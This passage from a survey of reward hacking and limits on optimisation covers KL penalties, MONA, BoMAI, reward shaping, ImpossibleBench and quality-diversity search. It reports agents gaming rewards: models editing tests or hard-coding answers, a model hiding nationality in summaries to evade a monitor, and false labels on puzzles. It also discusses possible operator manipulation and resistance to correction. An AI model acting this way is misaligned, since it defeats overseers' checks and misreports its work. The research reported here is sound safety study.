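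They also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. A separate program scored the tone from 0 to 1 and gave an empty reply 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of these empty exchanges into the text. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, and continuing the silence added little. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Yet it is hard to believe that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

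GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model used as the judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. The agents taught badly but caused no catastrophe, and the proof concerns an imitator that no real computer could run. The experiment also doesn't confirm that the highest-scoring policies are generally simple, which the proof relies on. It does show that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which the reference model assigned a low probability, and make it permanent.

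Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator assigns it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. If one of the models is correct, an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the trusted person. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well, and an ensemble of networks would be safe only if it covered all the relevant possibilities.

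### When the reward has rare, very large errors

A KL penalty can also fail when the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. As t grows, the probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially if the error distribution is light-tailed, like the normal distribution, but more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

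Suppose that under the reference model the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for large t. A new policy could raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference model. It would gain at least 10 points of proxy reward on average, since it scores more than t about 10/t of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be 0.15 nats with t at 1,000, and only 0.0003 with t at a million. So the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its outputs are on average hardly better than the reference model's.

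When errors are light-tailed, limiting KL divergence also limits the expected error. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true value. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models, and their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extremely high score. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

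That is only partly reassuring. The researchers couldn't search all possible texts, and independence probably fails in practice, because in earlier experiments true quality eventually fell as training pushed the proxy up. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Developers can prevent this failure by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new flaw. For example, a trading agent whose recorded losses stop at a fixed amount has no incentive to avoid losing more than that.

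### Stopping early

An alternative to penalising distance from a starting point is to stop training before optimising the proxy starts to lower the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this decline happens in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy became stronger.

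They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All the possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the return increases fastest. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face of the solid, and then along the surface. Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction differs from the proxy's by at most an angle θ. A move at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is at most φ + θ away from the true one, so it is certain to increase the true return if φ + θ is less than 90°. If θ is 30°, training should stop once the best available move is 60° or more away from the proxy's direction.

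In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, this rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, and designers who have overlooked a flaw in their reward will probably set that limit too low.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of quantilisers and KL penalties in *MONA*. They argue that a policy's statistical distance from a starting point isn't directly related to how dangerous the policy is, and that designers who can't detect reward hacking have no good way to decide how strong the limit should be. They instead propose limiting how far ahead the policy is trained to optimise.

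### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the whole return, so it reinforces an early action if that action leads to reward later. MONA maximises only r₀ + A, where r₀ is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what the action leads to.

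MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early step earns little reward itself but lets a later step earn more. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using programming problems. Gemini first wrote ten tests for a program, and another model graded whether they were valid and correct. Gemini then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA training never credited the test-writing step with the reward the program earned later. The model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

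In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model soon stopped triggering the monitor, yet scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide this information in the tone of the summary. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with the same income, job and spending. The MONA model got about the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

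The researchers varied the horizon directly in a small gridworld. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the episode. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, earning the reward twice. An agent trained with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in only one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent sometimes failed at the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well.

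The overseer must not base approval on results. For the loan task, the researchers also had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used its reward as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. Even using a prediction market to set the approval could bring them back, since traders might notice that a hidden signal will lead to a high reward and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why.

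If the approval used in MONA accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. But the overseer has to be able to see why an action is good, so Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought monitoring and fixing individual problems would be enough.

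MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, which is hard when a single step might be an entire program. A policy trained with MONA can also still plan ahead. Training no longer rewards it for setting up later hacks, but it may have learned to pursue long-term goals in another way, such as by imitating text written by people who pursue them.

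### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, that plans ahead only to the end of an episode, which takes place in a sealed room. BoMAI runs on a computer in the room and communicates by text with a human operator, who types replies and enters rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

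BoMAI acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Gaining money or power in the outside world is therefore useless to it, which makes it an exception to Omohundro's argument about drives. BoMAI can still influence the outside world through the ideas the operator carries out, but the design gives it no reason to aim for that influence.

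This reasoning has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards come about. It could theorize that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is whatever number ends up in a certain part of the computer's memory. The two theories make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the number.

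The designers therefore make BoMAI prefer theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, ten extra cells divide that weight by 1,024. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards needs memory to track the outside world during the episode, while a harmless theory doesn't need to do this until the episode is over.

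According to the theorem, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a harmless theory from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes but is needed less and less often.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The room really is sealed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.
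- BoMAI's list of possible theories includes the true one. In practice, the list has to contain something like every computable theory of the world, so no real computer could run BoMAI.
- Every sufficiently accurate theory that would give BoMAI a reason to interfere with the outside world needs more memory during episodes than the truth does.

The safety result depends mostly on the assumption about memory. To support it, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible, but it has to hold for every accurate theory, so a single compact exception could undermine the proof.

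The theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes it takes before BoMAI becomes safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about that period. One is that long before BoMAI knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens.

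Inside the room, BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator. If the task is to solve a problem, it earns reward for a convincing solution, even if the solution is wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest having it argue against its own proposals in later episodes, so that the operators become better judges. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could carry out such a threat only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving. Their answer assumes that the operator recognises the danger. An operator who believes a bad answer may also act on it and cause harm that BoMAI never aimed for.

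### The case for a general limit

Each of these methods requires designers to choose a setting, such as q, λ, the stopping point or the length of a step. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation even though nobody can calculate where the danger begins. Their argument has four parts:

1. Training never produces exactly the policy that its objective calls for, because networks, data and computing time are all finite.
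2. The objective never captures exactly what the developers want.
3. If the resulting mismatch has heavier tails than the true value, optimising further can make the true value fall, in some cases without limit. Nobody can measure these tails in advance, because nobody can write down the true value.
4. Capable agents tend to preserve themselves and resist correction, so developers who go too far may be unable to undo the mistake.

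They conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of their models.

The first two points are hard to dispute. The third is weaker because, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, the mathematical results hold only for particular families of distributions. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. However, the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and most of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues showed no fall in true reward. Neither finding shows what would happen with much more capable systems. The fourth point relies on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad and others dispute.

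The proposal is also hard to apply if nobody knows where the breaking point is, because developers then can't tell how large a safety margin they need or whether existing systems have already passed that point. Weaker optimisation isn't always safer, either. A thorough search may find a policy that scores well on both the proxy and the true reward, where a more limited search would have stopped at a loophole. Limiting optimisation makes most sense where a mistake would be irreversible, because developers can't follow their usual practice of training a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it.

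## What changes when reward is rare?

Developers limit search to keep training from finding high-scoring policies that nobody wants, but when reward is sparse, or rare, training may not find any rewarded policy. Suppose an agent makes 20 moves with four options each, and only one of the 4²⁰ possible sequences earns a reward. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Every attempt before the first success scores 0, so the scores provide no basis for choosing one policy over another.

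A search this weak won't find many loopholes either. But an agent that learns nothing is useless, so developers usually start from a policy that already has some skills, or add rewards for intermediate steps. The original reward gives little guidance on what the agent should do between one reward and the next, so these additions largely determine it.

### Finding a reward and learning from it

Researchers use the term "exploration problem" for the difficulty of reaching any reward at all. A little extra feedback makes the problem much easier. If the agent in the example also earned a reward for getting the first ten moves right, it would need about a million attempts (4¹⁰) to find the first half. Once it could repeat that half reliably, it would need about another million to find the second. If it received a signal after every correct move, 80 attempts would be enough to find the whole sequence.

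When a reward does arrive, the agent has to work out which of its actions earned it. This is called the credit-assignment problem. Dharna and colleagues give the example of the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader and earns a badge. The agent must leave the first town to win any badges, but leaving brings no immediate benefit.

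Discounting further reduces the weight of a distant reward. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), an OpenAI project, trained agents to play the building game Minecraft with a discount factor of 0.999. After making the iron pickaxe they use to mine diamonds, human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find one. A reward 10,000 actions away counts for about 0.000045 of its nominal value.

In the dungeon game NetHack, winning requires fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents win so rarely that rewarding only wins teaches them nothing. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters or collects gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

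### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate progress. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

The 5 by 5 grid (with its walls in place) shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose the goal is worth 10, each step towards it earns 1, steps away carry no penalty, and the agent has 100 steps. If it walks straight to the goal, it earns 8 + 10 = 18 and the episode ends. If it steps back and forth for all 100 steps, it earns 50. The best plan is to go back and forth for 92 steps and then walk to the goal, which earns 46 + 8 + 10 = 64. An agent that can't keep track of time can't follow this plan, and will do better to avoid the goal altogether.

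The potential-based bonus, γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), avoids the problem, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. The potential Φ(s) is a rough measure of how promising state s is. For an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does the corresponding term for every other state between the first and the last. Only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

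On the grid, the designers could set the potential to minus the number of steps left to the goal. Without a discount, a step towards the goal then adds 1 and a step away subtracts 1, so a loop adds nothing. Every policy gets 8 extra points in total, so the direct route is worth 18 and going back and forth is worth 8. The difference is 10, the same as without bonuses.

The 8 points for going back and forth come from the last step, when time runs out and the potential jumps to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee for finite episodes holds only if the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end. Otherwise the agent also collects the potential of its final state, and might choose a dead end with high potential over the goal.

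*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states the same result for single decisions. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best even if the potential is badly wrong. According to *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021), no other form of bonus has this guarantee. That paper proposes a weaker guarantee that protects only long-term behaviour.

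### What the guarantee costs

A bonus that can't change the ranking of policies can help only by making good ones easier to find, and it doesn't always do that. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) points out that adding a potential has exactly the same effect on Q-learning as starting with different estimates. It also proves that a potential has no effect on the average update in policy-gradient methods, another large family, and can make individual updates noisier. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of a potential depends on the initial estimates and the original rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase the benefit.

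Developers therefore often use bonuses without the guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), language models wrote intermediate rewards that didn't have the potential-based form. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't be collected endlessly, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for delaying the end of the task, as on the grid.

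### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the designer's ranking of policies. A group around Satinder Singh at the University of Michigan asked whether an agent should have the designer's reward in the first place. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the measure by which a designer (or evolution) judges an agent from the reward that the agent learns from. For a given agent and a given range of environments, they define the optimal reward as

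r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)].

Here h is everything that happens while the agent learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F is the designer's measure. The definition does not require r* to resemble F.

In one experiment, an agent lived in a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. F counted only the time steps after meals when the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't count toward F, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on food alone included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. Some agents with a larger incentive to drink spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

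Another experiment put food in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than leaving it shut, so the agent learned to open boxes while they were all still empty and could start eating as soon as food appeared. Someone who knew F and watched only the first half would have seen the agent doing something of no value to its designer.

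Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, trace this to the agent's limits. They simulated a bird that looked for worms in three corridors and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Finding the worm could require looking eight steps ahead. A bird that planned fewer steps often saw no reward in any of its plans, so it moved at random. The researchers added a reward for actions that the bird hadn't recently taken from its current square, which made it search systematically. In some cases, this helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. The added reward didn't help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, or one that couldn't plan at all.

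In a second version, the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and its memory didn't record which squares it had already checked:

| Agent | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | about 116,000 |
| Moving at random | about 167 |
| With the best reward found | about 13 |
| With full memory of where it had looked | about 9 |

The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying something new as to eating, although the designers cared only about worms.

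Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from the designer's measure, because it could maximise that measure directly. Every real agent has limits, so designers will often have a good reason to reward something other than what they want. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward while the agent learns.

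This gives a formal reason to expect substitute goals wherever a process selects limited agents by their results. But the evidence comes from tiny worlds. It also concerns the rewards agents learn from, which need not match any aim their policies end up with. A substitute works only as long as it stays connected to the real goal. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, an agent with the thirst penalty would still have a reason to walk to the water.

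### Novelty in Pokémon

Sorg and colleagues' reward for new actions is an intrinsic reward, which encourages exploration without reference to the task. The programmer Peter Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that he tried something similar in *Pokémon Red*. His software stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded the agent whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them.

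At first this worked, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. Their movements kept producing new screens, each new screen earned a reward, and standing there was easier than walking to the next town. If eight characters could each stand on any of five squares, they could produce 5⁸ = 390,625 different screens without the agent doing anything.

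Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imaginary agent that can't stop watching a screen full of static. Whidden solved it by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that registered only that flowers were present, not exactly how they looked, wouldn't have got stuck, but they warn that it might fall into a similar trap at a higher level of description.

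The flaw was in the added reward, and the game's own rewards couldn't correct it because the agent never got far enough to earn them. (Some methods drop the task reward altogether and search only for novelty, which raises questions of its own.)

### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

An intrinsic reward can also come from a language model. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the short messages that report events in the game NetHack, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers trained a network to turn these choices into a reward, which shrank each time a message was repeated in a game. Without that reduction, agents got stuck in endless loops, looking for armour and weapons that they couldn't use with their available actions.

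Agents trained only on the reward from Llama's preferences scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, as Sorg and colleagues' theory allows. They also played more like people. Players start with a pet and earn points for killing it. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99% of games, compared with 33% for agents trained on Llama's preferences.

A harder task offered 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Other methods had made no real progress on it without human demonstrations. When Klissarov and colleagues combined the 50 points with Llama's reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.) But it almost never went beyond the first level. Instead, it did the following:

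1. It survived for up to thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mould and ate the corpse. A player who is hallucinating sees monsters as other creatures and characters.
3. It stayed close to another monster without attacking it, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle.
4. The software checked only whether the Oracle seemed to be next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

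Agents trained only on the 50 points never found this trick, presumably because they didn't survive long enough or explore widely enough. With both rewards, agents learned the skills from Llama's reward, and the task reward made it worthwhile to use them this way. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", since neither reward produces the behaviour by itself.

The researchers then reworded the instructions to Llama with little change in meaning. The agent trained on the resulting reward went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Both routes earned the same 50 points, so the task reward did not favor the honest one, and the difference came from a few words in the prompt to a different model.

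Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task in which success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Their method still found the Oracle, but less often. It could therefore learn the skills needed for the intended route, but the easier route had kept it from doing so.

### Minecraft items that the agent never crafted

The Minecraft agents show how much depends on prior training. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* started with a foundation model, a large network that had learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video. Reinforcement learning then trained it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. The agent earned points for each item it needed along the way, such as 1 for a crafting table and 4 for an iron pickaxe, but rewards could still be thousands of actions apart.

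With the same rewards, the result depended on the starting policy. An agent that started with random parameters received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. An agent that started from the foundation model reached a reward of about 13. The best agent started from an "early-game" model, which had been trained further on videos of the opening minutes of play. It reached a reward of 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games.

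A KL penalty kept the agents close to their starting policy during this training, to preserve skills that had not yet earned a reward. Without the penalty, the early-game agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It had probably forgotten how to make a wooden pickaxe while it was learning to chop wood.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent that started from the foundation model also discovered a flaw. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player can't use the item, and the game doesn't count it as crafted. But the code that calculated the reward did count it, so the agent collected points for items it hadn't made.

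The early-game agent didn't do this. According to the researchers, it had seen people craft the first few items correctly so often that it usually did the same. The points system suggests why that matters. A phantom crafting table and a real one both earn 1 point, but with a real one the agent can make tools and mine with them, earning up to 20 more points before it finds any diamonds. An agent that regularly gets that far loses many points by taking the shortcut, while one that has never used a table successfully has no experience of the difference and gets its point faster from the phantom.

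It isn't clear how much harm the flaw did. The researchers quoted by Dharna and colleagues suspect that it kept the agent from learning even the steps before a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the agent trained from the foundation model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, which it couldn't have done without real tools. According to the paper, the agent got no further because the foundation model hardly ever smelted iron. The two accounts may describe different training runs.

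### Pass-or-fail reward for language models

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with a reward of 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

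Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts, and once in 100 attempts cheats by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one honest solution is 1.6%, and the chance of at least one cheat is 15%. The first success that training reinforces will therefore probably be a cheat, and will certainly be one if the problem has no honest solution. Reinforcing it makes cheating more common in the next round.

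*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses such problems to measure cheating. It takes programming tasks from existing test sets and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. A program can then pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. Some models edited the tests, while others used subtler methods, such as redefining how the programming language compares two values. The wording of the prompt, the model's access to the tests and the kind of feedback it received affected how often it cheated.

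This way of counting avoids the usual difficulty of deciding which successes are honest. It leaves some doubt about intent, though, because a model might believe the tests are right and the description is out of date. *ImpossibleBench* tests models after training, so it can't show that pass-or-fail rewards caused the cheating.

Tasks that are hard but possible can also have this effect. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, making tasks harder led to more exploits. Unsolved tasks were also part of the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

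Developers can try to remove broken tasks before giving them to a model. *SpecGuard* (2026) has a language model translate the description and the tests into Lean, then looks for a formal proof that no program can satisfy both. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, it missed 8.1% of the conflicts, while a language model that judged the tasks directly missed 39.8%. The system could prove only 67% of the conflicts, even when it had both the original and the altered tests to compare. Developers who have written a faulty test won't have a correct version to compare it with. The proof also covers only the translation, which may not match the original task.

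Developers could also reward a model for reporting that it can't do a task. Under a strict pass-or-fail reward, an honest report earns 0, the same as a failed attempt and less than a successful cheat. But if a report always earned 0.3, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem would do better to give up. Developers could avoid this by rewarding reports only on tasks they have proved impossible, though an honest report on a broken task they hadn't proved impossible would still earn nothing.

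## What changes when the search has no fixed end?

The designer of the Pokémon agent rewarded it for reaching new screens only because he wanted it to win badges. Some researchers drop the final goal and build systems that keep producing new behaviour, tasks or programs, with no target that would end the search. Their model is biological evolution, which produced eyes and brains without aiming at either. They also drop the goal because the intermediate steps towards a difficult result often score badly, and a search that keeps only what scores well would discard them.

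### Novel but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who sees a system's products one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

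- It is novel. If the observer stops learning at t, then for every later product T there is an even later one, T′, that is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- It is learnable. Studying more of the history always helps: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing static isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned how likely each shade is, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, the television fails the second condition, because having watched the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

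Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. The agent AdA trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its abilities kept surprising observers for about a month of training and then began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over a month.

A fixed score tells designers when to stop and gives them some basis for prediction, since whatever the search finds will probably score well. But a system can have a fixed reward and still be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, whose reward for winning never changed. Its opponent did, because it played against versions of itself, and each improvement created a new problem to solve. (Go is a finite game, so this can't literally continue forever.)

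### One cycle of a quality-diversity search

Novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity algorithms also score candidates, but compare scores only among those that behave alike.

Suppose designers want a collection of different gaits for a two-legged robot. They describe each gait by the share of time that each foot touches the ground, and divide each share into ten bands, which gives an archive with 100 places. In MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm of this kind, a cycle goes roughly like this:

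1. The algorithm picks a gait from the archive and changes it slightly.
2. It runs the new gait in a simulator and measures both foot contact and distance covered.
3. Foot contact determines the gait's place in the archive. If that place is empty, the gait goes in, however slow it is.
4. If another gait is already there, the new one replaces it only if it covers more distance.

The search therefore keeps a clumsy hop that covers one metre alongside a walk that covers 20, as long as it hasn't found a better movement of the same kind as the hop. A later variation of the hop may be fast.

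An archive with 100 places is finished when each place holds the best gait possible there. The search can go further only if the tasks change too. POET, another example from Hughes and colleagues, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them, and moves agents between courses. Some of its agents learned courses that direct training couldn't solve. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can handle every terrain its format can describe.

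With an archive, designers have to measure each candidate's behaviour correctly as well as its score. In ordinary training, a candidate benefits from an error in its score. With an archive, it can also benefit from an error in the description of its behaviour, especially one that places it in an empty part of the archive, where it has no competition.

### A walker, a level designer and a puzzle writer

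Dharna and colleagues report that Sumeet Batra's team ran a quality-diversity search on a simulated humanoid, using foot contact as the measure of behaviour. The usual version of this task ends an attempt when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. The team removed that limit to see what the search would find. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground all the time, but the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with foot contact near zero for both feet.

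The search broke no rule, since the researchers had removed the height limit, the only rule that prevented this gait. But the gait did contradict their unwritten assumption that moving forward requires feet. Dharna and colleagues mention no fix, though restoring the limit would presumably exclude the gait. Whether it should be excluded is debatable, because the team had asked for diversity and a robot with broken legs might need to move like this.

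PAIRED, a method for generating training tasks, had a more serious problem. It trains a level designer alongside two players, the protagonist and the antagonist. The level designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. An impossible level earns 0 − 0 = 0, and a trivial one might earn 10 − 10 = 0. A level that the antagonist can handle but the protagonist can't yet might earn 8 − 3 = 5. This reward is meant to produce levels that are hard for the protagonist but possible.

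When the researchers applied PAIRED to robot control, training failed. The level designer could change the resistance of a joint while a player was moving. It appeared to tell the two players apart, and made the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. If the antagonist then scores 10 and the protagonist 0, the designer earns 10 − 0 = 10, more than it would from a fair level. The researchers never established how the designer distinguished the players, but they may have begun to move differently, which would have let it identify them from the robot's current position.

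The boundary in this case was the assumption that both players face the same test. Dharna and colleagues don't report a repair for this either. Giving both players the same resistances, fixed before either starts, would remove the opportunity.

In ACES, one language model writes Python programming puzzles with solutions, and another labels each puzzle with the skills it requires. A puzzle either requires or doesn't require each of ten skills, so the archive has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 places, one for each combination. In one experiment, the archive started with only three puzzles. The first model began to write comments above simple programs that falsely described them as requiring advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. Trivial puzzles with false labels came to fill most of the archive.

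The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. Dharna and colleagues describe the puzzle writer as lying, but their account doesn't show that it intended to deceive. If the system used stored puzzles as examples for new ones, a comment that had once helped a puzzle get an empty place would have spread to later puzzles without any such intention.

A related project, Rainbow Teaming, searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The archive filled with odd prompts that led the classifier to flag safe answers. The researchers switched to a judge that compares candidates instead of scoring them one by one, which was harder to exploit.

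### Searching over programs

Language models can propose sensible changes to code, which makes it practical to run the same kind of cycle on computer programs. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026), and typically also supplies the evaluator, which scores candidates (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then picks programs from its database, has language models modify them, compiles and scores the results, and stores the best correct ones (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the language models are agents that also run their own experiments between official evaluations.

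The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the cycle to the programs that make the changes. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace them with tests. They start with a single coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. Then they repeat these steps:

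1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

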